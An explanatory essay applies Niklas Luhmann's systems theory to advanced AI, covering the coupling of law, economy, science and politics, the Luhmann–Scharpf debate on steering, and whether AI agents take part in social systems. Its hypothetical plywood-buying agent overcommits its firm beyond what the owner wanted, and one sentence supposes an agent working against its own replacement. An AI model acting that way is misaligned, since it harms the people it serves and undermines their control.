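# Advanced AI and the coupling of law, economy, science and politics

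## What does it mean to call law, economy, science and politics separate systems?

Social systems theory is the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's account of how modern society works. Luhmann (1927–1998) held that society consists of communications, and that in modern times these have separated into large systems, including law, the economy, science and politics. Each system deals with one kind of problem according to its own logic. The systems depend heavily on one another, but none ranks above the others and no central body directs them all.

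The theory is decades older than today's AI, and Luhmann made only passing remarks about computers. It is relevant to AI because the same kind of model can now draft a contract, price a loan, assess a benefit claim and write up an experiment. Some researchers fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them, without any takeover. Whether that could happen depends partly on how these systems connect and where people fit into them, and Luhmann had unusually definite views on both.

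Those views came out of an unusual career. According to Stichweh's *Niklas Luhmann*, Luhmann trained as a lawyer, worked at an administrative court and then in a state ministry of culture, and became a sociologist mostly through private study. At Harvard in 1960–61, he met Talcott Parsons, from whom he took the concept of a social system. The University of Bielefeld made him its first professor in 1968.

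### Communication, and where it leaves people

In Luhmann's theory, society consists only of communications, not of people. *Unlocking Luhmann* (Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, 2021), a glossary of the theory, divides a communication into information, utterance and understanding. When someone remarks that it is raining, the information is the rain, which the speaker selected from everything they could have mentioned. The utterance is the act of mentioning it, which the speaker does for some reason, perhaps to get out of a walk. Understanding happens when a listener distinguishes the information from the utterance, and only then has a communication taken place. A rumbling stomach also provides information, but it isn't communicating because nobody treats the sound as an utterance. The listener doesn't have to understand correctly, since people can reply to a remark they have misunderstood and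 the exchange continues.

A communication ends as soon as it occurs, so a social system lasts only while new communications connect to earlier ones, as when a court cites an earlier judgment.

Human beings fall outside this chain. For Luhmann, a mind is also a system, but it consists of thoughts, which lead to further thoughts and never enter a conversation directly. So people belong to society's environment, a term he uses for everything that a system is not. The term implies nothing about their importance. Other payments therefore determine what a house is worth, whatever the buyer intends, and other papers determine a conference paper's scientific standing, whatever the researcher hopes.

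At the same time, Baraldi and colleagues hold that communication is impossible without minds, and that the physical world can affect society only through them. A virus, for example, makes no social difference until somebody notices something and says so. Stichweh places machines outside social systems too, arguing that they do not process meaning, but this position was easier to defend before computers could hold conversations.

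Some readers found this view anti-humanist. Stichweh reports that Luhmann liked to reply that independence from social structures is a kind of freedom for a person. The reply has some merit, since a court that judges what a defendant did has no claim on the rest of the defendant's life. But it assumes that the systems cannot run without minds, and if they could, being outside them would look much less like freedom.

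### The four function systems

Tribal societies were divided into similar kinship groups, and later societies into ranked estates or castes. Each group, estate or caste gave its members a complete way of life. Modern society is divided by function. Each function system handles one problem for the whole society, and the same person takes part in several of them in a day. Roth and Schütz (2015) point out in *Ten Systems* that a nobleman could not also be a commoner, whereas a single event can now be an economic, a political and a media event at once.

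The drawback of this specialisation is that one system cannot stand in for another. More legal decisions do not make up for a shortage of money, and a government cannot make a theorem true by voting for it. Baraldi and colleagues describe the change as a loss of redundancy, meaning that each function can now be performed in only one place in society.

A function system's code determines what belongs to it. The code is a two-sided distinction that the system uses to sort everything it handles. Science classifies communications as either true or untrue, with no third value, so a refuted hypothesis is still part of science. The code doesn't determine which side applies in a given case, so each system also needs programmes, which are changeable criteria for assigning cases to one side or the other. A parliament can repeal a statute, which is a programme, but not the distinction between legal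 and illegal.

Most function systems also have a medium, which makes people more likely to accept what they would otherwise refuse. The economy's medium is money. Someone who badly wants a house, for example, will accept that a stranger gets it because the stranger paid for it.

| System | Function | Code | Medium | Typical programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Keeping expectations stable even when someone disappoints them | legal/illegal | legal norms | statutes, court procedures |
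| Economy | Managing scarcity and providing for future needs | payment/non-payment, built on ownership/non-ownership | money | prices, budgets |
| Science | Producing new knowledge | true/untrue | truth | theories, methods |
| Politics | Making collectively binding decisions | government/opposition, or superior/inferior | power | government and party programmes |

The literature disagrees more than the table suggests. Roth and Schütz found published lists of function systems with anywhere from five to fourteen entries, and settled on ten themselves. The two could not agree on the code of politics. Their table gives government/opposition, but they also discuss superior/inferior, which they describe as more elementary. They take the function of politics to be the limitation of power, whereas Luhmann's own formula is binding decisions. They list "norm" as the medium of law, while Baraldi and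 colleagues count norms among its programmes. These choices make little difference to the argument about AI, but they do suggest that analysts partly construct a code rather than simply finding it in a courtroom or a parliament.

### Closure and irritation

Operational closure is the claim that a system continues only through its own operations, so nothing outside the system can determine what it does. Luhmann adapted the idea from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who used the word autopoiesis for systems that produce their own components. On Baraldi and colleagues' reading, it makes no sense to call a system "a bit" closed, because closure does not come in degrees.

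Law, economy, science and politics can be separate systems and still depend on one another. Courts need budgets and laboratories need grants, and Luhmann did not deny this. A system's programmes can take in criteria from elsewhere, so funders and ministers have a large say in which questions scientists study. But they cannot make a result true by paying for it, because somebody still has to produce evidence that other scientists can build on.

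A bribed judge is a harder case, because the bribe causes the judgment, in the ordinary sense of "cause", but does not give it legal force. That force depends on further legal acts: the clerk enters the judgment, the bailiff enforces it, and an appeal court may quash it on legal grounds once the bribe comes to light. Closure therefore concerns what counts as a legal act and leaves open how far money influences those acts. This makes it a weaker claim than it first appears, since it gives no assurance that judges will resist the influence of money or software. Baxter's *Niklas Luhmann's Theory of Autopoietic Legal Systems* (2013), a critical introduction to this part of the theory, examines the relation of law to politics and the economy, among other problems.

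Outside events still affect a system, which registers them and responds to them in its own terms. Luhmann called this irritation. A drought raises the price of wheat in the economy, while in politics it may lead to a quarrel between government and opposition over relief for farmers. Neither response follows from the drought alone, and Luhmann was therefore sceptical about how far politics can steer anything else.

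The theory remains disputed. Its concepts are very abstract, as Luhmann conceded in a foreword to the glossary, and they depend on one another, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against them. Critics also object that describing society as self-continuing communications leaves no place for the agency of people who campaign, refuse or bend a rule.

### Where organisations come in

Decisions belong to organisations in this theory. An organisation is a social system with members, and its communications take the form of decisions. Banks, courts, ministries and universities are all organisations in this sense.

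Baraldi and colleagues list what limits the decisions an organisation can take: its programmes, its channels of command, and the persons who hold its posts. A ministry can change who holds a post without changing the post's tasks, and vice versa. Persons matter because their contacts, training and reputation shape decisions in ways that the role does not prescribe. This is about as close as Luhmann's framework comes to discretion, the room that officials, judges, traders and others have in applying a general rule to a case.

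An organisation can operate in several function systems. A court gives judgments, but it also pays salaries out of a budget that politicians set. A large bank makes payments and signs contracts, while its lobbyists talk to ministers and its economists publish papers. ReviseSociology's *Niklas Luhmann and Systems Theory* (2025) mentions the university as a link between education and the economy. Research makes the university part of science as well.

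Nobody can write to or sue a function system such as the economy or science. Anyone who wants to change what happens in one therefore ends up dealing with organisations, such as banks or universities, and with the people or AI systems that make their decisions.

### Structural coupling

If every system is closed, something has to explain why they fit together as well as they do. Luhmann's explanation was structural coupling, a lasting link through which two systems regularly affect each other without merging. He treated closure and coupling as a pair, including in the title of his 1992 article on the legal system, *Operational Closure and Structural Coupling*.

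Law and the economy connect through property and contract. A signed contract commits a firm to payments and creates claims that a court will enforce, which allows strangers to trade with each other. Traders keep inventing new kinds of deal, and these bring new kinds of dispute to court. Economic change therefore puts steady pressure on the law, but judges decide the disputes using legal concepts and earlier cases.

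A constitution similarly links law and politics. It lets a governing majority turn its aims into law, provided the majority follows a set procedure and judges may review the result. Luhmann regarded constitutions and fundamental rights as decisive steps towards a society of separate systems. Wansleben (2020) accepts their importance but finds structural coupling and Luhmann's general scepticism towards the state too limiting for a full account of how the modern state stabilises the boundaries between politics and the other systems.

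Taxation connects politics and the economy. Legislators set a tax rate for political reasons, firms and households treat it as a cost and rearrange their payments, and the resulting revenue limits the next budget. Central banks also connect the two. A legislature gives the bank a mandate, and the bank's officials set an interest rate, which everyone else faces as the price of borrowing. The officials can make credit more or less expensive, but firms worried about their prospects may still choose not to borrow.

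Expert advice is the usual link between science and politics. When a minister asks whether to close schools during an epidemic, epidemiologists reply with estimates and margins of error, which someone then has to turn into a yes or no. Good science may not help with that decision, and a finding that settles it may later prove wrong.

Commentators differ slightly on what happens when two function systems come into contact. Baraldi and colleagues hold that the systems can share one communication, such as the signing of a contract, before each connects it to its own further operations. Stichweh, more cautiously, describes the shared event as an impression that an observer can get. On both accounts, the systems separate again immediately. The contract leads to payments in the economy and, if there is a dispute, to pleadings in court.

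The more couplings there are, the more the systems irritate one another, and Baraldi and colleagues conclude that nothing at the level of society as a whole can regulate this irritation.

### One mortgage in four systems

Suppose a couple takes out a mortgage to buy a flat. In the economy, the mortgage is a payment to the seller now and repayments over many years, with interest as the price of the loan. In law, it is a contract, together with the lender's right over the flat if the couple fails to pay. In politics, it may serve an aim, since many governments favour home ownership and some support it through the tax system. In science, it is one row in a dataset for an economist who studies household debt.

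Two years later one of them loses a job and the repayments stop. In Luhmann's terms, their worry is outside society, except for what they say to each other about it. But Baraldi and colleagues note that something that fails to happen can still be information, and here the missed payment becomes information of several kinds.

In the economy, a loan default is a missed payment. The bank receives less money than it planned for and may set some aside to cover the loss. If enough borrowers default, it will charge later borrowers more. The bank can respond in these ways before anyone has established that someone is in the wrong.

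That question belongs to law, where a default is a disappointed expectation. The contract still binds the couple after they break it, because legal norms exist to uphold expectations even when people violate them. A judge has to decide who is in the right, and may rule against the bank. If the bank failed to send a notice that the statute requires, it can lose the hearing even though the couple owes the full debt.

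Mortgage defaults matter in politics mainly when there are many of them. Fifty thousand in the year before an election matter a great deal because the opposition can blame the government for them. Scientists can use the same defaults as evidence, for example on whether people stop paying because they lose their jobs or because their homes are worth less than they owe. A result that contradicts the researcher's hypothesis is still useful because it narrows down what may be true.

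These answers do not add up to a single verdict. The judge can halt the repossession while the loan remains a loss in the bank's accounts. Suppose parliament then passes a moratorium on repossessions. Judges treat it as a new programme and apply it. Lenders treat it as a cost, and may respond by charging new borrowers more or turning riskier ones away. A law meant to help people keep their homes would then make it harder for others to buy one, even if no one at the bank or in parliament wanted that. Economists may document the effect some years later, and ministers may or may not take notice.

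### Tight coupling is a different thing

Engineers use "coupling" in another sense. They call processes tightly coupled when they react to each other so fast that there is little time or slack to intervene. This can happen between parts of a chemical plant, or within a single system such as the economy, when two trading programs respond to each other's orders within milliseconds.

Structural coupling is a lasting link between systems, and it can operate very slowly. In the mortgage case, the contract structurally couples law and the economy, yet months may pass between the first missed payment and the loss of the flat because notices have to be sent and a hearing held. During that time the borrower may find work, a bank employee may agree to lower instalments, or a judge may discover that the papers are defective. Such delays give people many of their chances to put things right, but they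 also have costs for the lender and sometimes for the borrower, whose debt keeps growing.

The two properties can also occur together. Some cryptocurrency lending runs on programs that sell a borrower's collateral as soon as its value falls below a set threshold. The borrower may still have a legal claim, so law and the economy remain linked, but the sale is complete before a lawyer reviews the case.

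## What could human steering mean in a society without a centre?

Anyone who worries that AI will erode people's ability to steer society assumes that people can steer it now. On Luhmann's account, there may be no human steering for AI to erode. If each function system continues only through its own operations, politicians cannot decide what happens in the economy or in science. And if people belong to the environment of all these systems, voters and customers are outside them too.

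Luhmann came close to this conclusion himself. In *Politische Steuerung*, an essay in a 2020 collection, he wrote that the answer to whether a society, a political system or an economy can be steered must certainly be no. But he added that this only shows the question is wrongly put. To ask a better question, we would have to say what steering is and who steers whom.

### Luhmann's argument

Luhmann set out his case in a chapter of a 1988 book on the economy, published in English in 1997 as "Limits of Steering". Mölders (2021) reviews three decades of work on the subject in *Irritation Design* and reports that Luhmann defined steering as the attempt to reduce a difference. Whoever steers compares the present state with a preferred one and tries to narrow the gap, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

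The difference that steering is meant to reduce exists only for the system that draws it. A minister may want unemployment to fall from 8 to 5 per cent before an election, but employers decide whether to hire by comparing what a new worker would cost with what the worker would bring in. The minister's measures may change that comparison, but the target plays no part in it. Luhmann concluded that the political system "can only steer itself". He accepted that this self-steering has enormous effects on the rest of society, but he denied that the effects count as steering, or that anyone can steer them.

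Politicians can still change the conditions under which others decide. They can forbid something or make it expensive, and Luhmann thought that most such measures work by making one economic programme more attractive than another. In Mölders's example, an environmental regulation may let one firm sell itself as a green producer, so that pollution falls, the government gains votes and the firm gains customers. The same regulation may bankrupt another firm. In both cases the outcome depends on the firm's accounts, and neither firm has to share the government's aim.

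A central bank is in a similar position when it raises its interest rate to cut inflation from, say, 6 per cent a year to its target of 2 per cent. Its committee can set the rate at which commercial banks borrow from the central bank or deposit money with it, but the effect on inflation depends on other people's payments. Commercial banks charge more for loans, usually after a delay and not all by the same amount. A builder puts off a new site, and a supplier who loses the order hesitates to raise prices. A family with a fixed-rate mortgage makes the same payments for years. A landlord with a variable-rate loan tries to raise the rent, which pushes inflation up for a while. None of these people is trying to bring inflation to 2 per cent. Some months later statisticians publish a new figure, and the committee compares it with the target and sets the rate again.

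If inflation does fall, one could say that the committee steered only its own rate, in response to its own figures, and that the economy reacted in its own terms. One could also say that the committee steered inflation, since it wanted lower inflation, had good reason to expect that more expensive credit would help, and got what it wanted. Luhmann preferred the first description. He wrote that whoever puts a purpose into the world must then play with it against the world, and that this cannot go well, or at least not as planned.

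### Scharpf's reply

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf preferred the second. He debated with Luhmann in September 1988, at a congress of German political scientists in Darmstadt, and his speech appeared in print the next year and again in Scharpf's *Ausgewählte Aufsätze aus den Jahren 1972 bis 2010*. If Luhmann was right, Scharpf argued, it was surprising how much worked. Oil companies sold unleaded petrol because environmental policy required it, whatever their protests. Schools brought in the "new mathematics" after politicians intervened, and later dropped it again. Cost control in British health care had led hospitals in practice to stop giving older patients organ transplants and expensive high-technology treatment. (The last case is a reminder that a policy can achieve its aim at the expense of the people it affects.)

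Scharpf admitted that his examples were trivial. He had chosen clear ones because Luhmann, who ruled out steering but took influence for granted, had never drawn a sharp line between the two. Scharpf was troubled that Luhmann's theory no longer allowed one to ask under what conditions steering succeeds.

Scharpf traced the problem to Luhmann's decision to define society as consisting only of communications. The firms, hospitals and research institutes that a government deals with need to understand more than one code. Firms have legal departments, and large research organisations have a commercial director alongside the scientific one. Politicians can learn other codes as well. Scharpf remarked that people can work out how currency speculators will react to a political decision without speculating themselves. Luhmann himself accepted that organisations can take decisions and bind themselves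 by them. Scharpf considered this a capacity for collective action and saw no compelling reason to deny it to other groups.

This left Luhmann's picture of a lone actor playing against the world. Scharpf agreed that such an actor would probably lose, but argued that political steering, where it happens, comes from several organisations that each control some of the means and consider what the others are likely to do. He relied on game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, which shows that such mutual anticipation need not continue endlessly and can settle on an outcome that everyone foresees.

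The outcome may still be bad. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Scharpf saw competing firms in this position. He argued that until the 1970s, national governments or the firms' own associations could suspend the competitive pressure on them when necessary. Once markets for goods and capital had become international, a national government could no longer shield its firms from foreign competitors, and its measures failed. This failure of steering had a definite cause, and Scharpf thought European institutions might repair it. One could not have identified either the cause or the remedy from Luhmann's general argument about codes.

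Scharpf made concessions in return. He expected the staff of a legal department to go on thinking in terms of legal and illegal more than the finance staff do. He found more examples of failed or abandoned steering than of success, and he agreed that law and money do little to change how families or schools bring up children. Scharpf (1991) added that socialist states had tried to subject other function systems directly to political logic, which blocked what those systems do well. So the two men agreed that a ministry cannot run a laboratory by political criteria and still get good science from it, but they disagreed about whether the obstacles to steering vary from case to case or follow from the structure of modern society.

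Some years after Luhmann's death, Scharpf returned to the subject with the sociologist Renate Mayntz, who had also argued with Luhmann. In *Politische Steuerung – Heute?* (2005), they recalled that Luhmann had once compared economic policy to the Hopi rain dance. To make the point that political steering does happen, they told the story of an old Baptist who, when asked whether he believed in infant baptism, replied that he had seen it done.

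Mayntz and Scharpf found mixed evidence on whether governments can steer an economy. In the economic crises of the 1970s, some countries kept full employment with fairly stable prices, while others suffered mass unemployment and rising inflation. But the successful policies differed so much between countries, and depended so much on circumstances, that Mayntz and Scharpf did not infer a general ability to steer. They compared governments to yachts in a regatta, with unreliable compasses and changing winds. Such yachts can be steered, but they may arrive late or not at all.

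By 2005 national governments had lost some control over their economies. Mayntz and Scharpf blamed this mainly on political decisions, above all the removal of capital controls. Free-market economists had won over politicians through the business press, through staff who moved between institutions and, in one earlier case, through a "seminar" that Oxford economists held for the British Labour cabinet. A government can therefore steer in ways that leave later governments less able to steer.

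Luhmann could have replied that oil companies sold unleaded petrol for an economic reason, to stay in business. That is correct, but it makes his claim less alarming. If people can get the result they intend by relying on how firms will react, they are not powerless just because they cannot make the firms' decisions for them. The other side also moved closer to Luhmann. Mayntz's later handbook chapter, *Steering*, defines steering by an actor, an instrument, a goal and a target group, and adds that the goal may not be achieved. She thinks small-scale steering remains part of political life, but that forceful guidance towards a defined end has become an illusion in so interdependent a world.

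### Between control and muddling through

Two of Luhmann's followers accepted most of his premises but still asked what legislators could do. The sociologist Helmut Willke, in *Forms of Societal Self-Steering*, rejects hierarchy as a general principle for guiding society. He proposes contextual intervention, or context steering, as a path between hierarchical control and muddling through. The government leaves decisions to the organisations concerned but changes the conditions under which they make them. For example, instead of telling banks which loans to make, it can require them to fund risky loans with more of their shareholders' money, so that the banks themselves bear more of the losses.

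As Mölders explains, Willke wanted organisations to recognise that they form part of one another's environment and to give up options that would damage it, which goes beyond responding to changed incentives. Willke later suggested that parliaments hand special problems to senates of experts, modelled partly on central banks and regulatory agencies. It is uncertain how often organisations would give up options for the sake of others. Mölders points out that only a tiny share of the messages around a system are noticed, and fewer still lead anyone to reconsider. A bank, for example, may treat a capital rule only as a cost and look for a way around it.

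The legal scholar Gunther Teubner made a related proposal for law in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983). He started from Max Weber's distinction between formal law, which consists of universal rules that trained lawyers apply, and substantive law, which legislators use to reach particular goals. He thought a third type, reflexive law, was emerging, in which the people concerned can regulate themselves democratically through set procedures. Legislators and courts set up these procedures and correct them when they work badly, but no longer take responsibility for the outcome.

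Under formal law, for example, a court enforces whatever wage the employer and the worker agreed. A minimum wage is substantive law, because parliament chooses the result. Under reflexive law, parliament gives unions the right to bargain and obliges employers to negotiate with them, but lets the two sides settle the wage. In *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, a reply to a critic, Teubner restated the idea of reflexive law in terms of self-reproducing systems.

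His reason for caution about substantive law was that it can go wrong in three ways, which he called the regulatory trilemma. The idea goes back to Teubner (1984), in *After legal instrumentalism?*, and there is a short summary in Krimpedia's *Trilema regulatório*, an entry in a criminology wiki. Imagine a statute that is meant to improve care homes by making staff record every meal, wash and walk:

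- The law may have no effect. Staff fill in the forms at the end of the shift, and the residents' days go on as before.
- The law may damage what it regulates. Staff take the forms seriously, and the time comes out of conversations with residents. Teubner's term for this is the colonisation of society by law.
- The law itself may suffer. To make the statute fit real homes, parliament fills it with aims from nursing, budgeting and party politics, until judges can no longer say with any consistency what it requires.

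Avoiding one of these failures can cause another. If inspectors find that the forms change nothing, the obvious response is to demand more detailed forms, which take more of the carers' time. If parliament tries to spare the carers by allowing for every local circumstance, the statute becomes vaguer.

Under reflexive law, bargaining between a large employer and a weak union may simply confirm who is stronger, and Teubner himself cited critics who made this point about informal justice. The idea was also open to other uses. *Reflexive* approaches had aimed at legal intervention that could learn, according to *Law after the welfare state*, whereas later writers drew on social norms to argue for limits on regulation. Teubner later became known for societal constitutionalism, which looks within a system for limits on its expansion. *Gunther Teubner's Critical Systems Theory* (2025) counts reflexive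 law as the first of three phases in his work.

Self-regulation therefore works best when somebody can step in if it fails. Mayntz notes that states usually keep the right to approve the rules private bodies make, and to intervene when those bodies don't meet their expectations. The threat of intervention leads the parties to compromise, because they expect to like an imposed solution even less. Political scientists call this effect the "shadow of hierarchy".

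### A working definition

These accounts can all explain how people make a difference without assuming that society has a centre. Human steering can therefore mean people's ability to change what a system does, either on purpose or because the system depends on their work and judgement, which is more modest than control. It takes four forms, and each can be described in Luhmann's terms or in Scharpf's.

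**Deliberate influence** includes votes, purchases and lawsuits. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in the Atlantic. Environmentalists campaigned against this, motorists boycotted Shell's filling stations, and Shell abandoned the plan. Luhmann could say that Shell reacted to lost sales, and Scharpf that the protesters got what they wanted. Mayntz and Scharpf stress that the boycott could push Shell in a particular direction only because the campaign explained the boycott's purpose. One test for this kind of influence is whether outcomes change when votes, purchases or judgments do. Mölders describes how skilled campaigners time their messages, find out which newspapers a legislator reads and reduce a mass of data to a few concrete cases. Influence is unevenly spread because not everyone has the means to do this.

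**Influence through dependence** requires no plan. A hospital short of nurses has to offer hours and pay that nurses will accept, even if none of them threatens to strike. Such influence is the basis of what writers on gradual disempowerment call implicit alignment. It also changes what it means for people to be outside society, because an environment that a system cannot do without, as communication cannot do without minds, has some influence over that system. One can measure this influence by asking what would stop, and how soon, if people withdrew their work, money or consent.

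In *Communicative competencies and the structuration of expectations*, Leydesdorff (2010) disputes that closure has no degrees and holds that systems which process meaning tend towards closure but never fully reach it. The definition of steering does not depend on this dispute, because even a completely closed system may need people to keep it going.

**Discretion** matters wherever somebody has to apply a general rule to a particular case. Mölders gives the example of a law on climate targets, which takes effect only through officials with their own background and experience. Mayntz lists the convictions of the people who carry out a policy as one reason its results differ from its goals, so one person's discretion can thwart another's vote. An observer would look at how many cases a person could decide differently and how often anyone does so.

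**The ability to stop or reverse a process** belongs to whoever can halt it in time or undo its results. An appeal court that quashes a judgment has it, as does a central bank that can end a boom by making credit more expensive. Mayntz and Scharpf attribute the end of an inflationary spiral of wage and spending demands in West Germany partly to the Bundesbank, the country's central bank, and its policy of stable prices. They argue that Britain and the United States needed a radical change of course. An observer would record who had the authority to intervene, who used it, how long the correction took and what could not be repaired.

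A society can have plenty of human steering and still be unjust, because dictators and owners of monopolies steer too. Mayntz criticises theories of political steering, including the tradition she helped to found, for assuming that governments want to solve common problems when they may mainly want to stay in power. It therefore matters whose influence survives as well as how much.

### How each form can fall on its own

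The four forms often strengthen or weaken together, but they don't have to. Take a city office that pays housing benefit. Residents elect the council that sets its rules, and they can challenge a refusal in court. Eighty caseworkers handle the claims and may accept a late one for a good reason. The head of the office can suspend any decision and restore payments.

Suppose first that the national parliament gives the council's powers over the benefit to an appointed board and abolishes the right to go to court. Residents then lose most of their deliberate influence. But the office still needs its eighty caseworkers, who listen to claimants' reasons, and its head can still suspend a decision.

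Now suppose that the council and the courts keep their powers, but the office buys software that processes routine claims. Ten of the eighty caseworkers remain, and they read every doubtful claim with as much latitude as before. A strike by all eighty would have stopped payments within days and forced the council to negotiate, whereas a strike now would delay only some difficult cases, and most residents would never hear of it. The office depends less on people, although claimants may see no change in how it treats them, and some may even get their money sooner.

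Discretion can disappear without any software. If the council replaces "good reason" with a fixed deadline of thirty days, a claimant who spent six weeks in hospital gets nothing, and a sympathetic caseworker can only explain the rule. The office still needs as many staff as before. Voters can demand the old wording back, and the head of the office can suspend refusals while the council reconsiders. The new rule also has an advantage if caseworkers were more generous to claimants who resembled them, as they may have been.

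The ability to reverse a decision is perhaps the easiest to lose without anyone noticing. Suppose the office starts selling its claims for overpaid benefit to a debt collector on the day it discovers each overpayment, under a contract that gives it no right to take the claims back. The council's powers, the size of the staff and the caseworkers' latitude all stay the same. A tenant then proves in court that the office miscalculated and she owed nothing, but the case takes eight months. By then the collector has taken so much from her wages that she has fallen behind on her rent and lost her flat. The city can compensate her, but it can't give her back the flat because another family now lives there.

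## Can an AI system take part in law or the economy, or only disturb them?

Luhmann wrote in 1997 that the computer was the only alternative in sight to the structural coupling of consciousness and communication, and he expected its consequences to be incalculable. *Sozialisierte Maschinen* (Anicker 2023) cites a similar remark from 1973, when Luhmann thought that the consequences of machines taking over such work were beyond even unrestrained speculation.

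In Luhmann's theory, the physical world can affect society only through minds. If computers could also fill this role, communication could continue with less help from people, and people would lose the influence that comes from society's dependence on them.

An AI system takes part in the economy or in law if further payments or legal acts follow from what it does, as they follow from a customer's payment or a clerk's entry in a register. If it can only disturb them, it is like a drought, which changes nothing in the economy until somebody responds to it. Luhmann's successors disagree about which is true.

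### An order for plywood

When its buyer retires, a furniture maker with thirty employees gives the job of buying plywood to an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out a task in many steps. The owner tells the agent to keep the workshop supplied as cheaply as possible and lets it spend up to €40,000 a month. The agent writes to four suppliers. One of them uses an agent too, and after ninety messages in one night the two agents agree on a price 11 per cent below the old one. In return, the furniture maker must buy at least €25,000 of plywood a month for two years. The agent signs electronically and pays a deposit of €10,000.

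The owner reads the contract three weeks later. The agent has kept to its monthly limit, but it has committed the firm to spending €600,000, and demand for wardrobes is falling. The owner would not have agreed to the second year.

Suppose a firm's AI agent places an order and pays a deposit, which the supplier then spends. In the economy, the deposit is a payment like any other, and nobody who later receives the money has a reason to ask who or what decided to pay it. A judge would ask, but would probably hold the firm to the contract, because the firm chose to use the agent and the supplier had no reason to doubt its authority. The order therefore has both economic and legal effects, whether the agent took part in the two systems or was only the firm's tool.

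### A partner that does not think

In *Artificial Communication?* (2017), the sociologist Elena Esposito, a co-author of the glossary *Unlocking Luhmann*, starts from Luhmann's view that communication happens when a receiver understands something as an utterance, whatever the other party had in mind. If a critic mistakes a shopping list by the poet Montale for a poem and writes an essay about it, communication has taken place, although Montale only wanted to remember what to buy. Communication in this sense doesn't depend on the writer's thoughts, so perhaps it can also happen when the writer is a system that doesn't think.

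Providing information can't be the only test, since a watch does that too. Esposito therefore asks whether there is double contingency, in which each side could act differently and chooses based on what it expects the other to do. A robotic toy only imitates this, because it reflects a child's own moods back to the child. A search engine offers more. Google's original ranking method ignored what a page said and counted the links to it, giving extra weight to links from pages that many others linked to. Users got an answer that nobody had composed, made from the choices of countless other users. The answer could really surprise them, but the surprise came from those other people rather than the machine. Esposito called this "virtual double contingency".

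Luhmann left open whether working or playing with a computer is communication, and so did Esposito in 2017. She published a book on artificial communication in 2022, and now holds that algorithms have learned to take part in communication without understanding any of it. Esposito (2025) concludes in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* that fears of an alien mind that might rebel are "groundless", because there is no mind to rebel. She still sees a problem of control, because algorithms pick up biases from their data and can carry out a task in a way the user never intended. For example, a system might propose closing all the factories to reduce injuries at work, or bribing customers to improve a firm's star rating.

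These examples make her reassurance less convincing, because a system without a mind can still persist in harmful behavior, even if it cannot feel resentment. On her account, a system that bribes customers has no desires, but the firm still faces a scandal. The plywood agent has no ambitions either, yet in principle such an agent might work against its own replacement simply because a change of agent could interrupt deliveries.

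The order also exposes a gap in the theory. Esposito says communication needs at least one participant who thinks, and all her cases include a person. Here, two agents exchange ninety messages without one. On a strict reading, communication about the contract begins only when the owner opens the file, three weeks after the economy has treated the deposit as a payment. Either some payments are not communications, which Luhmann could hardly accept, or communication can go on for a while without anyone understanding it.

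Her 2017 claim that no algorithm can produce possibilities that are not already implicit in its data also looks weaker now. Later that year, Google DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without any human games and beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But AlphaGo Zero could learn by playing against itself because the rules of Go determine who wins. A purchasing agent cannot learn business that way, and much of its ability to judge whether an offer is reasonable still comes from letters that people wrote.

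Baecker, in *Who Qualifies for Communication?*, reads Luhmann's remark more boldly, as a hypothesis about a "next society" that gives up the idea that only humans can communicate. He notes that this idea is fairly recent, since earlier societies also talked with gods, spirits and animals. He argues that humans qualify for communication because they have independence, self-reference and complexity, so anything else with these properties would qualify too. He thought computers probably did not qualify yet, but said that a sign to look for is the parties correcting each other's errors.

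The two plywood agents could easily show that sign. One might point out that the other had confused 12 mm board with 18 mm, and the other would then amend the offer. Independence is harder to show, because Baecker means by it that a participant can turn away and leave. The agent can break off talks with a supplier, but it cannot ordinarily stop working for the furniture maker.

### Computing without making sense

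Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025) give a more cautious answer in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, which looks at how machines are tied to the people around them. Ordinary software is strictly coupled to its programmers, who specify in a formal language what it will do. (This differs from what engineers call tight coupling, where processes depend on each other with little slack between them.) A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, is coupled to society more loosely. It learns patterns from huge amounts of recorded communication, and no programmer can say exactly which patterns or why.

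The difference shows when something goes wrong. Suppose the furniture maker had used an ordinary reordering program, set to buy 200 sheets whenever stock fell below 50, and it had bought 2,000. People would have called the program broken, and a programmer could have found the faulty line. No line of code contains the agent's decision to accept a two-year minimum. Buyers often accept such terms in return for a discount, so it is hard to call the agent broken for doing the same.

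Zönnchen and colleagues nevertheless deny that language models make sense of what they process. In Luhmann's theory, making sense requires a system to draw the distinction between itself and its environment within its own operations, which is called re-entry. People do this when they ask whether a threat is real or only their own anxiety. A language model may produce the sentence "Is this step correct?" while solving a problem, but Zönnchen and colleagues regard this as merely the most plausible continuation of the text. They write that minds think, society communicates and language models compute. They doubt that language models will ever achieve re-entry but do not rule it out.

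Zönnchen and colleagues base their case partly on the claim that a model can revise its own workings only when people intervene, for example by retraining it. This was already a demanding criterion in 2025, and it has become less useful since, because an agent of 2026 can keep notes, test its own work and abandon a failing plan without retraining. These abilities may still fall short of re-entry. But a supplier who receives a corrected order can act on it either way, so deciding whether an agent is capable of re-entry does not settle whether it can take part in law or the economy. Zönnchen and colleagues partly concede this at the end of their paper, where they ask, with Luhmann, what would follow if machines formed their own couplings with minds and society.

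### A programme inside an organisation

Roth and Lien (2026), in *When Programmes Disagree About Programmes*, examine the organisation that uses the machine rather than the machine's inner workings. They propose that a language model, like a purchasing rule, is a decision programme, and that its output has social consequences when later decisions build on it. By this standard, the plywood agent is as much a part of the firm as the old purchasing rules were, since the production schedule and next year's budget are now based on its order.

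Programmes can also respond to programmes elsewhere. When one organisation runs a credit-scoring system, others adapt their risk rules to the scores they expect from it. Roth and Lien suspect that such chains can count as communication, even if no person follows them from end to end, as long as later steps refer selectively to earlier ones and come to rely on expectations about what will follow.

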